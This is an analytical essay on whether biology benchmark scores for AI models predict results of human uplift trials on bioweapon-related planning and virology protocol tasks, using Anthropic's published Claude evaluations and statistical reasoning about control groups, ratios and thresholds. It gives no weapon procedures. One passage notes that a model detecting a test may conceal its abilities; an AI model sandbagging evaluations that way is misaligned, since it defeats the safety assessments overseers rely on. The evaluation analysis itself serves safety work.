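# Do benchmark scores predict how much AI models help people in misuse trials?

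## What it means for a benchmark to predict uplift

Companies that build large language models check each new one for dangerous abilities before they release it. Much of this work concerns biology, where the worry is that a model could help someone make a weapon they could not have made alone. Most of the published numbers come from two kinds of test, benchmarks and uplift trials. A benchmark is a set of tasks that a model does by itself, scored the same way for every model. In an uplift trial, one group of people does a task with a model's help, a control group does the same task without it (usually with internet access only), and graders mark what both groups produce. Uplift is how much better the assisted group does.

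Uplift is always measured relative to what a control group can do. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who run uplift trials and found that what control groups may use varies widely, from basic internet search to human experts or other software. They also call "uplift" a misnomer, because some trials find no gain.

Developers run benchmarks on every model but run trials, which are more expensive, on only a few, so they would like to infer trial results from benchmark scores. It is unclear whether they can. Zhang, Knight and colleagues started from this gap in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Models kept improving on biology benchmarks, but it remained unclear whether they improved untrained people's performance more than the internet did.

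### An invented example

Suppose the task is a harmless one, repairing a broken boiler. A tester asks two models the same 100 questions about boiler faults. Model A gets 50 right and Model B gets 70. These are benchmark scores, and the tester obtained them without any householder using the models.

A research group then runs a trial of each model, a year apart. Householders read a description of a broken boiler and write a repair plan, which heating engineers mark out of 100. Participants have two hours in the trial of Model A and a whole day in the trial of Model B, so even the control group does better in the longer trial.

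| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 50 | 70 |
| Control group's score | 20 | 40 |
| Assisted score | 44 | 68 |
| Difference from control | 24 | 28 |
| Uplift ratio (assisted ÷ control) | 2.2 | 1.7 |

Model B has the higher assisted score and the larger difference, but Model A has the higher ratio. If the second control group had scored 48, Model B's difference would have fallen to 20 and Model A would have led on the difference too, even though the models and what their users wrote would have been the same.

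The models' ranking can differ between measures only because the trials had different control groups. With one shared control group, all three measures would rank the models the same way, because subtracting the same number from both scores, or dividing both by it, doesn't change their order. Developers often don't have a shared control group. Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), the safety report that accompanies the model, describes a virology trial in which participants had two days in one round and four in a later round. The later control group scored higher, so Anthropic calculated each round's ratios using that round's control group.

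Each measure can mislead when used alone. The assisted score includes whatever participants could have done without help. The difference depends on the rubric, so a 24-mark gain on a boiler plan cannot be compared with a 24-mark gain on another task. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, therefore recommend the ratio, which has no units. But the ratio is infinite when the control group scores zero, which they propose treating as a warning flag. A high control score also limits the ratio. If the control group scores 60 out of 100, a perfect assisted score gives a ratio of only 1.67. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) similarly argues that states and other well-equipped groups may gain little in relative terms because they start high, but that a modest absolute gain by these groups could matter more.

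Some trials also count critical failures, meaning errors that graders judge would make the whole plan fail, so a lower number is better. The variety of measures makes studies hard to compare. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) has a table of trials from 2023 to 2026 that gives results as differences in means, passes and fails, ratios, and multiples of accuracy.

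### Four meanings of "predict"

The statement that benchmarks predict uplift can mean at least four things, and they need different evidence.

The most modest claim is that, of two models, the one with the higher benchmark score gives its users more uplift. In the boiler example, this is true if uplift is measured as a difference but false if it is measured as a ratio. To support the claim, researchers would have to test several models on the same task, with comparable participants and preferably a shared control group. They would also need enough models to rule out luck, because two models will fall in the expected order half the time by chance.

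A stronger claim is about slope, meaning how much uplift rises with each benchmark point. Model B scored 20 points higher on the benchmark and had 4 more marks of uplift, which gives a slope of 0.2 marks per point. Any two models with different scores give a slope, but it means little unless the models are spread over the benchmark's range and the trials are precise. If each of the four group averages in the table could be off by 5 marks, a slope of 0.2 is indistinguishable from zero. The slope also may not be constant. *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, warns of abrupt jumps and gives the example of coding agents, whose use rose sharply once they became good enough for real work. SecureBio sees no easy way to predict where such a point lies in biology.

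Prediction proper means taking a new model that has a benchmark score and no trial, and forecasting its uplift within a stated error: 30 marks, say, give or take 6. The "give or take" has to come from forecasts for models that played no part in fitting the formula, checked against real trials. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a regression of the form

U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

where U is the uplift, each BM is a score on one benchmark, and each β is the amount of uplift that goes with a point on that benchmark. A developer would then keep human trials for spot checks and for models whose forecast crosses a danger line. This is a proposal, and they have not fitted such a formula to data. The obstacle is the number of trials. A formula with five benchmarks can normally match the results of any five models exactly, even if those results are pure noise, so it needs many more models than benchmarks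 before its errors mean anything.

A threshold claim holds that a model scoring below some line gives no worrying uplift. It makes no prediction about models above the line, so it can be true even if higher scores don't consistently go with greater uplift. Trials of low-scoring models can test the claim, and substantial uplift in any of them would count against it. Developers have little reason to pay for trials of models that already look harmless, so this evidence is scarce. The low score also has to reflect what the model can do. As SecureBio notes, scores are usually lower bounds, because better prompts, extra tools or further training can raise them, and a model that detects a test may conceal its abilities. Wrongly clearing a dangerous model is a far worse mistake than wrongly flagging a safe one, because it could be catastrophic.

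### The benchmarks that recur

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is SecureBio's set of practical virology questions, many about troubleshooting in the laboratory. Anthropic uses a version that combines text with images and requires the model to select every correct statement and no incorrect ones, so partly correct answers get no credit. Expert virologists average 22.1%. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, Claude models went from below the expert level to comfortably above it within a year. Several developers use the test and share it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

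Anthropic's two long-form virology tasks, which resemble projects more than exams, require a model to use tools to design a workflow and write laboratory protocols in a multi-step process. The model succeeds only if it gets every subtask right. Anthropic developed the tasks with SecureBio and the consultancies Deloitte and Signature Science. The tasks are also the clearest example of a threshold claim in use. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), Anthropic treats a score below 50% as ruling out the level of danger in question, a score above 80% as ruling it in, and a score in between as a reason for more evaluation.

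SecureBio's creative biology questions test the unusual knowledge that someone would need to engineer harmless organisms in new ways. Biology PhDs scored 14% on a subset. Anthropic described the questions as a weak proxy for work on novel weapons: it expected a model that did badly to be of no help, but could not say what score should count as a pass. It dropped them from its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), citing concerns about how the tasks were specified and scored, among other reasons. (Anthropic has also run a "creative biology" trial with human participants, which is a separate thing.)

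These benchmarks do not always rank models in the same order. On VCT, scores rise with each release across four successive Claude models: Sonnet 4.5 scores 39.7%, Opus 4.5 47.7%, Opus 4.6 48.3% and Mythos Preview 57.4%. On one of the long-form tasks, the same four score 89%, 84.5%, 79% and 81%, nearly the reverse order. The rank correlation between VCT and that task is −0.8, on a scale from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Between VCT and the other long-form task, it is 0.8. The reversal may well be noise, because the long-form scores are close together and Anthropic takes the best of several attempts. Still, if uplift rises with VCT scores across these four models, it cannot also rise with scores on the first long-form task, so any claim about prediction must be about a specific benchmark.

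Anthropic's benchmark and trial results are also mismatched. The benchmark score is the highest that any tested version of the model reached, whereas trial participants use a single version, a helpful-only model (trained without refusals) from an earlier stage of development.

### Why not simply run the trials

Cost is the main reason to use benchmarks instead of running a trial for every model. SecureBio estimates that a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and a fraction of that for each new model, while a well-powered trial, meaning one large enough to detect the effect being studied, costs millions. It thinks researchers might repeat such a trial once a year, but could not do so for every release. SecureBio builds benchmarks and so has an interest in the comparison, but the researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed, who run trials themselves, also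 say that testing one more model means recruiting a new group of participants. Vaccaro and colleagues add that a large study can take months, by which time newer models have appeared.

Developers do run cheaper trials, with fewer participants. In its virology protocol trial for Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared 12 assisted participants with a control group of 6. Results from groups this small are very uncertain, but anyone testing whether a benchmark predicts uplift has to rely mostly on trials like these.

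Anthropic already makes a small inference from benchmarks to uplift. Trials take so long that they have to begin before a model is finished, so Anthropic compares benchmark scores to check that the trial and released versions of the model have similar capabilities. SecureBio would like to go much further and find "correlates of uplift", benchmark results that track trial results closely enough for a few trials to serve as reference points for a large amount of cheap testing.

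### Reasons to expect a link, and reasons to doubt it

The case for a link is simple. People can copy. Suppose a model working alone would score *m* on the trial task and an unaided person would score *h*. If people adopt the model's answer a fraction *d* of the time, whether or not it is right, and otherwise rely on themselves, then

assisted score = *d* × *m* + (1 − *d*) × *h*

uplift (as a difference) = *d* × (*m* − *h*)

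With the same people and the same control group, a better model must give more uplift, and each extra point adds *d* marks. Experimental evidence supports this mechanism. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), which drew on ratings from over 420 people, found that one form of assistance made participants significantly more accurate when the AI was right and gave no meaningful benefit when it was wrong. A model that is right more often should therefore help more often.

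The formula also shows how a model can score higher on a benchmark without giving more uplift. In the boiler trials, *m* − *h* is 30 for both models, if each would score the same on the repair plan as it did on the questions. If *d* were 0.8 in both trials, the uplift would be 24 marks each time. Model B's benchmark lead would add no uplift, because the extra hours would have raised its control group's score by the same amount.

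Predicting uplift from a benchmark also assumes that the benchmark measures *m*. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of multi-step biology tasks, notes that high scores on question-and-answer tests show expert-level knowledge but not whether a model can apply it in multi-step work with tools. Leaked answers can also raise a score without any gain in ability. And a benchmark becomes less informative as models approach its maximum score, which is called saturation. Two models could then have nearly the same score but differ in how much they help people. The speaker in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk on biology evaluations, calls many of them "pretty much saturated" but still sees a lot of uncertainty about what models can do. By the time of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had concluded that its automated benchmarks for the more severe of its two danger levels could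 no longer rule much out.

The fraction *d* isn't constant either, because it depends on the user. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, reports a pilot in which 78 people forecast real events, some with a model and some without. Unaided people had an average squared error of 14.7 (lower is better), and the models alone averaged 5.5. People who mostly adopted the model's answer averaged 10.4. Nine who used it to check a guess they had already made averaged 31.7, far worse than unaided people, and nine who reasoned back and forth with it averaged 3.8. Ming sorted people into these styles after the fact and the groups are tiny, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The title's claim about benchmarks also goes further than the data, because Ming does not compare assisted accuracy across models and uses the participants' own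 cognitive test scores as the analogue of a benchmark.

Copying works badly when the user cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. Several of the experts who probed Mythos Preview for Anthropic thought it helped most where the user knew least. One cautioned that this impression might come partly from missing errors outside one's own field. The experts also found that the model presented speculation as confidently as established procedure. An interviewee at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues to expect little uplift for a complete beginner, but said the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use such tools. In that case, uplift would rise while the model and its benchmark score stayed the same.

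Finally, benchmark questions cannot test some obstacles to misuse, and most trials do not test them either. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, another AI developer, says that its trial of written plans left out tacit knowledge, laboratory skill, troubleshooting, access to materials and equipment, and whether the protocols would work. Anthropic likewise acknowledges that written protocols may correlate poorly with real execution. *BioTIER* (2026) cites the results of one laboratory trial as a sign of a gap between benchmarked knowledge and laboratory capability.

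Suppose a model doubles the share of people who write a sound plan, from 40% to 80%, but only one in twenty people with a sound plan can carry it out. The share who succeed from start to finish then rises from 2% to 4%. The uplift ratio is still 2, but the difference has fallen from 40 percentage points to 2. A trial with 40 people in each group would produce, on average, about one success in the control group and two in the assisted group.

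## Planning a weapons acquisition: three Claude models in 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) gives benchmark scores and uplift trial results for both, along with a trial result for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Three models is a very small sample, but all three went through much the same trial and most of the same benchmarks, so their rankings on the two kinds of test can be compared.

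### The trial

Participants had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Each group had 8 to 10 people. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Anthropic recruited participants through two outside firms, Sepal AI and Mercor, and gave participants no guidance on how to use the software. Deloitte graded the plans with a rubric covering the key steps.

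| Group | Mean score | Difference from control | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 25% ± 13 | | |
| Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 17 points | 1.70 |
| Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 38 points | 2.53 |

Because the two models share a control group, Opus 4 leads on all three measures. (The rounded scores give 63 ÷ 25 = 2.52. Anthropic presumably calculated 2.53 from unrounded ones.)

A ratio of 2.53 means that people with Opus 4 earned about two and a half times as many marks as the control group, not that they were two and a half times as likely to succeed. All participants, with or without Claude, wrote plans with critical failures, so if Anthropic had counted only plans without them, every group would have scored zero and there would have been no ratio. However, Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that people with Claude 4 models wrote plans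 with substantially fewer critical failures than the control group.

### What would have counted as dangerous

Anthropic considered the risk acceptable if the ratio was 2.8 or below, and expected significant additional risk if it was 5 or above. It acknowledged that a written plan is a much weaker test than a real attempt, but used similar thresholds anyway to be cautious.

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) point out that Anthropic explains neither where these thresholds come from nor how the unpublished rubric works. They also note that the upper threshold, five times the control group's 25%, would be a score of 125%. If scores stop at 100%, even perfect plans would have a ratio of only 4, and no model could have reached the upper threshold in this trial. Anthropic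 does not state the range of possible scores. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues more broadly that developers usually don't explain why their results, which often look strong, indicate safety.

Anthropic gives an alternative upper threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without defining it. A gain of 80 percentage points would also be impossible from a starting score of 25%. More likely, 0.8 means an assisted score of 80%, because Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* describes a pre-registered threshold of that kind for the earlier trial. If so, the uncertain zone in this trial ran only from 70%, the assisted score that corresponds to a ratio of 2.8, to 80%. Opus 4's users scored 63%, below that zone.

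### How precise the ratio is

Whether 2.53 is really below 2.8 depends on what "± 13" means, but Anthropic does not define it in its account of the trial or in the chart's caption. It could be a standard deviation, which measures how much individual participants' scores varied, or a standard error, which measures how far the group's average is likely to be from the average of a very large group. It could also be a 95% interval, which extends about two standard errors on each side of the average.

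Suppose it is a standard deviation and each group had nine people. The standard error of each average is then 13 ÷ √9, or about 4.3 points. That is 17.3% of the control group's score and 6.9% of the Opus 4 group's score. The relative uncertainty of the ratio combines the two:

√(0.173² + 0.069²) ≈ 0.186

For a 95% interval, multiply this by 1.96, which gives about 0.366. A ratio behaves more regularly on a logarithmic scale, so the limits come from dividing and multiplying by e^0.366, or about 1.44, instead of subtracting and adding. The interval around 2.52 then runs from about 1.7 to 3.6. The same calculation under the other two readings gives very different answers:

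| If "±" is a | Opus 4's ratio, 95% interval | Sonnet 4's ratio, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.7 to 3.6 | 1.1 to 2.5 |
| 95% interval | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Standard error | 0.8 to 7.5 | 0.5 to 5.3 |

These ranges are approximate, and a method designed for small groups would make them somewhat wider. Under the last reading, the trial would be almost uninformative, because Opus 4 might give no uplift or far exceed the upper threshold.

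That reading is unlikely. A standard error of 13 points in a group of nine implies a standard deviation of 39. If scores run from 0 to 100, a control group averaging 25 would have that spread only if about two people scored close to full marks and the other seven close to zero. It is hard to believe that anyone with only the internet wrote a nearly perfect plan, especially since every plan had critical failures. Under either of the other readings, Opus 4's interval includes 2.8 and excludes 5.

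Most of the uncertainty in the ratio comes from the control group, because its average is lower and an error of the same number of points therefore changes the ratio more. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, Opus 4's ratio would have been 2.8 with no change in its users' scores. Chance could easily produce a shift of that size in a group of nine.

The comparison between the two new models is firmer because it doesn't depend on the control group. Opus 4's users scored 21 points higher than Sonnet 4's, with a 95% interval of about 10 to 32 points if "±" is a standard deviation and 4 to 38 if it is a 95% interval. But some of the gap may be because Anthropic tested an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4, which it thought was probably less capable than the released model.

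### Regrading Sonnet 3.7

Anthropic first published a higher ratio for Sonnet 3.7 than the one in the Claude 4 card. It had run two trials of the model, and participants in each had 12 hours over two days. Participants from Sepal AI averaged 24% without the model and 50% with it. Anthropic employees averaged 27% and 57%, and one of them reached 91%. The ratio was about 2.1 in both trials.

Deloitte later updated its rubric. Under the new version, Sonnet 3.7's users scored 53% higher than the control group (a ratio of 1.53), down from about 110% higher originally. Anthropic does not explain what changed in the rubric, give the regraded scores, or say whether the new ratio covers one or both of the original trials.

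Regrading was sensible because ratios from different rubrics aren't comparable, but it reversed the order of the two Sonnet models. Sonnet 3.7's ratio fell from 2.1, above Sonnet 4's 1.70, to 1.53. That drop of almost 0.6 is more than three times the gap of 0.17 that now separates the two models. Sonnet 4's interval also includes 1.53 under every reading of "±". The trials therefore give good evidence that Opus 4 helped more than the tested version of Sonnet 4, but very little evidence about which Sonnet model helped more.

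### The benchmarks beside the trial

Anthropic found that the models ranked in the same order on both long-form virology tasks as in the regraded trials, with Sonnet 3.7 lowest, then Sonnet 4, then Opus 4. Anthropic also used four parts of LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions on laboratory biology from the research organisation FutureHouse. The order was the same on the three parts that cover understanding protocols, working with DNA sequences and planning molecular cloning, but not on the fourth, which covers interpreting figures.

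The models ranked differently on VCT. Opus 4 scored slightly higher than Sonnet 3.7, and Sonnet 4 scored lower than both. Anthropic called the test saturated because even Sonnet 3.7 had scored above the expert average, but there was still room for higher scores, which later Claude models achieved.

Anthropic also tested the models on 33 questions that Deloitte staff wrote about biological weapons. Graders compared each model's answers with answers experts gave in 2024. Sonnet 3.7 beat the experts on 18 questions and the two newer models each beat them on 17, all below Anthropic's threshold of 27. The one-question difference is doubtful because Sonnet 3.7's score is listed as 17 in its own system card. Anthropic considers the scoring unreliable because it depends on human graders.

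| Test | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 | Same order as uplift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift ratio | 1.53 (regraded) | 1.70 | 2.53 | |
| Long-form task 1 | below Sonnet 4 | 55% | 83% | Yes |
| Long-form task 2 | below Sonnet 4 | 63.5% | 72% | Yes |
| LAB-Bench, three parts | lowest | middle | highest | Yes |
| VCT | middle | lowest | highest | No |
| Expert-comparison questions | 18 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 | No |
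| Creative biology questions | 0.41 ± 0.10 | 0.37 ± 0.08 | 0.45 ± 0.08 | No |

It makes sense that the uplift results agree with the long-form tasks, because both involve long work in which an early mistake can ruin the rest, while VCT and the creative biology questions test separate pieces of knowledge. But the models' order on the long-form tasks has the same weakness as their order on uplift. In its own card, Sonnet 3.7 scores 69.7% on a 13-part long-form virology task, higher than either of Sonnet 4's scores, but in the Claude 4 card it scores below Sonnet 4 on both long-form tasks. Anthropic must have changed the task or the scoring between the two cards, and it does not explain how.

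If both sets of results had stayed as first published, Sonnet 3.7's ratio of 2.1 would put the models in the same order as VCT and the creative biology questions do, with Sonnet 4 last. So the choice of rubric determines which benchmarks appear to predict uplift. Even with the regraded figure, a match between a benchmark's ranking and the uplift ranking is weak evidence, because a benchmark unrelated to uplift would put three models in the right order one time in six.

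The long-form scores also don't give a stable estimate of uplift per benchmark point. From Sonnet 4 to Opus 4, the assisted score rose by 21 points, while the long-form score rose by 28 points on the first task and 8.5 on the second. The assisted score therefore rose by 0.75 points per benchmark point on the first task and about 2.5 on the second.

Another difficulty is that Anthropic summarises repeated attempts in different ways. The long-form scores use each model's best result in five attempts. For the creative biology questions, Anthropic uses the average, because someone misusing the model couldn't tell which answer was correct. Taking the best of 30 attempts at each question instead raises Sonnet 4's score from 0.37 to 0.74 and Opus 4's from 0.45 to 0.81. Participants in the planning trial had no answer key either, so an average is probably closer to what they got from the model. Yet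 the creative biology benchmark is one of those on which the models' order differed from their order in the uplift results, although the differences between its scores are small enough to be noise.

More models would help this comparison, but they are hard to add. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, compared seven AI companies and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic. Ho and Berg consider OpenAI's o4-mini broadly as capable as Opus 4, but note that it is unclear how it would have done in Anthropic's trial. Anthropic's later trial used a different task, writing virology protocols.

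### Why only Opus 4 got stricter safeguards

Anthropic uses AI Safety Levels to match its safeguards to a model's abilities. Level 3 (ASL-3) is for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use weapons of mass destruction. This level requires stronger protection against theft of the model and against misuse, including classifiers that block dangerous biological content. A model can stay at Level 2 only if Anthropic is satisfied that it falls short of the Level 3 threshold.

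The benchmarks were inconclusive for Sonnet 4. Its long-form scores of 55% and 63.5% fell between 50% and 80%, the range in which Anthropic requires more evaluation. It had also passed the expert average on VCT, but so had Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had already released at Level 2. The trial and the expert testing were more reassuring. Sonnet 4's ratio of 1.70 was well below 2.8, and Deloitte staff who spent three days probing the models found it similar to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly less capable than Opus 4.

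The evidence on Opus 4 was more worrying. It scored 83% on one long-form task, above the 80% threshold, and 72% on the other. Deloitte's testers saw substantially more risk in some parts of the process, and several outside partners said the model was qualitatively different from any they had tested. Its uplift ratio of 2.53 was still below the 2.8 limit, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out Level 3. That was reasonable given how wide the interval was. Ho and Berg also think the decision was largely justified, although they don't consider the tests strong evidence that the models enable amateurs to build biological weapons.

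Anthropic thus used the benchmarks and the trial as separate evidence, without trying to predict one from the other. Its decision to put stronger protections on Opus 4 did not rest entirely on either. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had decided after releasing Sonnet 3.7 to put these protections on its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet established that they were necessary. Anthropic said in the accompanying announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, that it might remove them if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

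The trial results mattered more for Sonnet 4, because Anthropic relied on them to justify leaving it at Level 2. Anthropic described the results as initial and planned further testing, but did not expect that testing to change the decision.

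## Writing a virology protocol: five Claude models, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic has also run a harder trial, in which biologists write a laboratory protocol instead of an acquisition plan. It has published trial results and benchmark scores for five models, from Sonnet 3.7 to Mythos Preview, which is the longest published series with both. Anthropic changed the time limit, one group's marks and the danger threshold during the series.

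### The task

Participants write a complete, step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a virus that is difficult to work with. Scientists have already published a method, so the trial tests whether people can gather and apply specialised knowledge rather than invent something new. The participants are PhD-level biologists with no background in biological weapons or biodefence. The control group can use only the internet.

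Deloitte designed the trial and its rubric. Graders score each protocol out of 96 points and check for 18 possible critical failures. Anthropic reports the average score as a fraction of the total.

### The results

| | Sonnet 3.7 | Opus 4 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted participants | ≈7 | ≈11 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Control participants | – | – | 11 | 6 | same 6 |
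| Days allowed | – | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Control score | ≈0.31 | ≈0.27 | ≈0.34 | 0.27 or higher | same group |
| Assisted score | 0.403 | 0.498 | 0.668, later 0.61 | 0.52 | between 0.52 and 0.68 |
| Uplift ratio | 1.32 | 1.82 | 1.97 | 1.9 or lower | 2.5 or lower |
| Mean critical failures | 9.57 | 8.36 | 5.8, later 5.6 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| VCT | 0.43 or lower | 0.43 or lower | 0.477 | 0.483 | 0.574 |
| Long-form task 1 | below 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.845 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
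| Long-form task 2 | below 0.635 | 0.72 | 0.912 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Creative biology questions | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.524 | 0.603 | dropped |

Some of these entries are estimates. Anthropic gives group sizes for only the last three models, but the averages suggest minimum sizes for the other two. If every protocol has a whole number of critical failures, an average of 9.57 requires at least 7 people (67 ÷ 7), and an average of 8.36 requires at least 11 (92 ÷ 11).

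The control scores for the first three models are the assisted scores divided by the ratios that Anthropic published with Opus 4.5. The control score is 0.31 for Sonnet 3.7 and 0.27 for Opus 4, so the two models probably had different control groups.

Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview share a control group of six people, whose average Anthropic shows only in a chart. *Section 2*, an unofficial online summary of the Mythos Preview card, reads the chart's lowest average as 0.27, for a control group, and its highest as 0.68, for Mythos Preview working alone. The chart also includes Opus 4.5's control group, so the 0.27 could be either group's score. Since 0.27 is the lowest average, the shared group scored at least that much, and Opus 4.6's ratio is at most 0.52 ÷ 0.27, or 1.93.

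The average for Mythos Preview's users is also uncertain. They wrote better protocols than Opus 4.6's users, who averaged 0.52. The protocols Mythos Preview wrote alone all ranked in the upper half of its users' distribution, so its users probably averaged less than 0.68.

### Better models or more time

Up to Opus 4.5, the benchmarks and the trial rank the models in the same order. Scores on VCT, both long-form tasks and the creative biology questions rose from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4, and again to Opus 4.5. The trial results also improved at each step, whether measured by assisted score, ratio or critical failures.

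The size of the improvement depends on the measure. From Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, the assisted score rose by 34%, but the ratio of assisted to control scores rose by only 8%, because the control group, which had four days instead of two, scored about 24% higher. Chance could also have contributed to the control group's higher score, since the two control groups had different members.

The choice of control group also mattered for safety. Anthropic had decided in advance that a ratio above 2 would be an important sign of rising capability. Opus 4.5's ratio was 1.97, but it would have been 2.44 against the two-day control group. Anthropic was right to use the control group that had the same amount of time, but with a different 11 people, the ratio could easily have been above 2.

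The trial also made Opus 4.5 look like a bigger advance than the benchmarks did. Anthropic reported that the model performed as well as or slightly better than Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 across its biology tests, with the notable exception of the trial, where it had "substantially higher scores and fewer critical errors". Part of the difference arises because the trial did not include Opus 4.1 or Sonnet 4.5, so it measured progress since the older Opus 4. Still, Anthropic cited the trial as one reason it was harder to rule out the next danger level.

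### Opus 4.5's changed score

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5's users averaged 0.668, with 5.8 critical failures. In the card for Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, Anthropic gave 0.61 and 5.6 for the same group, without explaining the change.

The new figures are odd because the users' protocols lost about 5.6 of the 96 points but had slightly fewer critical failures. The total number of critical failures across the ten participants fell from 58 to 56.

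The most likely explanation for the change is that graders marked some or all of this group's protocols again. A new rubric for the whole series would probably have changed Opus 4's results too, but those were only rounded, from 0.498 to 0.50 and from 8.36 to 8.4. Adding or removing one participant can't easily explain the change either. The later group had ten people. If Anthropic had removed an eleventh, that person would have had to score about 125%. If it had added a tenth, that person would have had to score about 9% and yet make only four critical failures, fewer than average.

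The change is small but affects the ranking. If the control score stayed at 0.34, Opus 4.5's ratio would drop from 1.97 to 1.80, roughly level with Opus 4's 1.82, even though Opus 4.5 scored higher on every benchmark in the table. If graders also re-marked the control group, the ratio could have moved either way. As with the acquisition trial, nobody outside Anthropic can work out what happened without the rubric or the individual marks.

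### Why Opus 4.6's users did worse

Opus 4.6 is the only model in the series whose users did worse than users of the previous model. They averaged 0.52, down from 0.61, and made 6.6 critical failures, up from 5.6.

The benchmark scores lead to conflicting predictions. Scores on VCT and the second long-form task barely changed, and the score on the first long-form task fell by more than five points. But the score on the creative biology questions rose from 0.524 to 0.603, which Anthropic called a substantial increase. Opus 4.6 was also the first Claude model to pass the lower threshold on all six short computational biology tasks, while Opus 4.5 had passed it on three. Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as its strongest biology model to date.

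Anthropic notes that participants using Opus 4.6 had three days, while those using Opus 4.5 had four. According to the Mythos Preview card, all participants had 16 hours to complete the task. If both groups could work for the same number of hours, the Opus 4.6 group only had less time to rest or think between sessions. That could still help explain the difference in results, but it probably mattered less than losing a quarter of the working time would have.

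The control groups offer a better check. If the shorter schedule made the task harder, people without a model should have done worse too. Opus 4.5's control group scored about 0.34, before any re-marking. The result for Opus 4.6 depends on what its own control group scored:

| If the three-day control group averaged | Opus 4.6's uplift ratio |
|---|---|
| 0.27 | 1.93 |
| 0.34 | 1.53 |
| 0.37 | 1.41 |

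Opus 4.5's ratio was 1.97 as first published and about 1.80 with the later score. If the three-day control group averaged 0.27, Opus 4.6 gave about as much uplift as Opus 4.5, and its users did worse only because everyone in that round did worse. If the control group averaged 0.37, Opus 4.6 gave much less uplift than Opus 4.5.

Knowing the exact average would not settle the matter, because the control group had only six people. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.13, which is one reading of the figures from the acquisition trial, the average of six people is uncertain by about 0.14 in either direction, more than the whole range in the table.

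Chance could also account for the difference between the assisted groups. Anthropic reports that the best Opus 4.6 protocol had two critical failures, and this puts a limit on how alike the ten participants can have been. For the group to average 6.6 with one person at 2, the other nine must average 7.1. Even if those nine were identical, the standard deviation would be about 1.6. If Opus 4.5's group varied as much, the difference between two groups of ten has a margin of error of at least

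2.1 × 1.6 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 1.5

where 2.1 is the multiplier for a 95% interval with groups of this size. The observed difference is 1.0, so it is well within the range of chance.

Another possibility is that participants had a weaker model than the one benchmarked, since they used an earlier snapshot of Opus 4.6. Anthropic observed that some snapshots did better on weapons tests and others on cyber or autonomy tests. It judged the trial snapshot comparable to the released model but did not publish that snapshot's scores.

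Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 probably helped people about equally. Anthropic's separate creative biology trial supports this, since it found no significant difference between the two models. The apparent reversal is therefore weak evidence against VCT as a predictor, because the models also scored nearly the same on it. It is slightly stronger evidence against the creative biology questions and the computational tasks, where Opus 4.6 scored clearly higher but its users did not write better protocols.

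### Mythos Preview with and without a user

Mythos Preview's users made 4.3 critical failures on average, the fewest in the series. Opus 4.6's users, who also had three days, made 6.6, so different time limits can't explain the gap. However, Anthropic had already published the 6.6 figure in February, which suggests that Mythos Preview's users were a separate group who did the task later. Anthropic claims a significant improvement only over the control group. It says their protocols were better "on average" than those of Opus 4.6's users.

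That caution seems right. If critical failures had a standard deviation of 2.5 in each group, the margin of error on the difference would be about 2.2, almost as large as the observed 2.3. The evidence for improvement across the whole series is much stronger. Critical failures fell by 5.3 from Sonnet 3.7 to Mythos Preview, about twice the margin of error under the same assumption, although the conditions may have changed in between.

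These averages cover only the assisted participants. The ratio of their average score to the control group's measures uplift, but the published figures leave it very uncertain. If Mythos Preview's users averaged 0.64, which is within the possible range, a control score of 0.27 would make the ratio 2.4, higher than for any earlier model. A control score of 0.37 would make it 1.7, lower than for Opus 4 or Opus 4.5.

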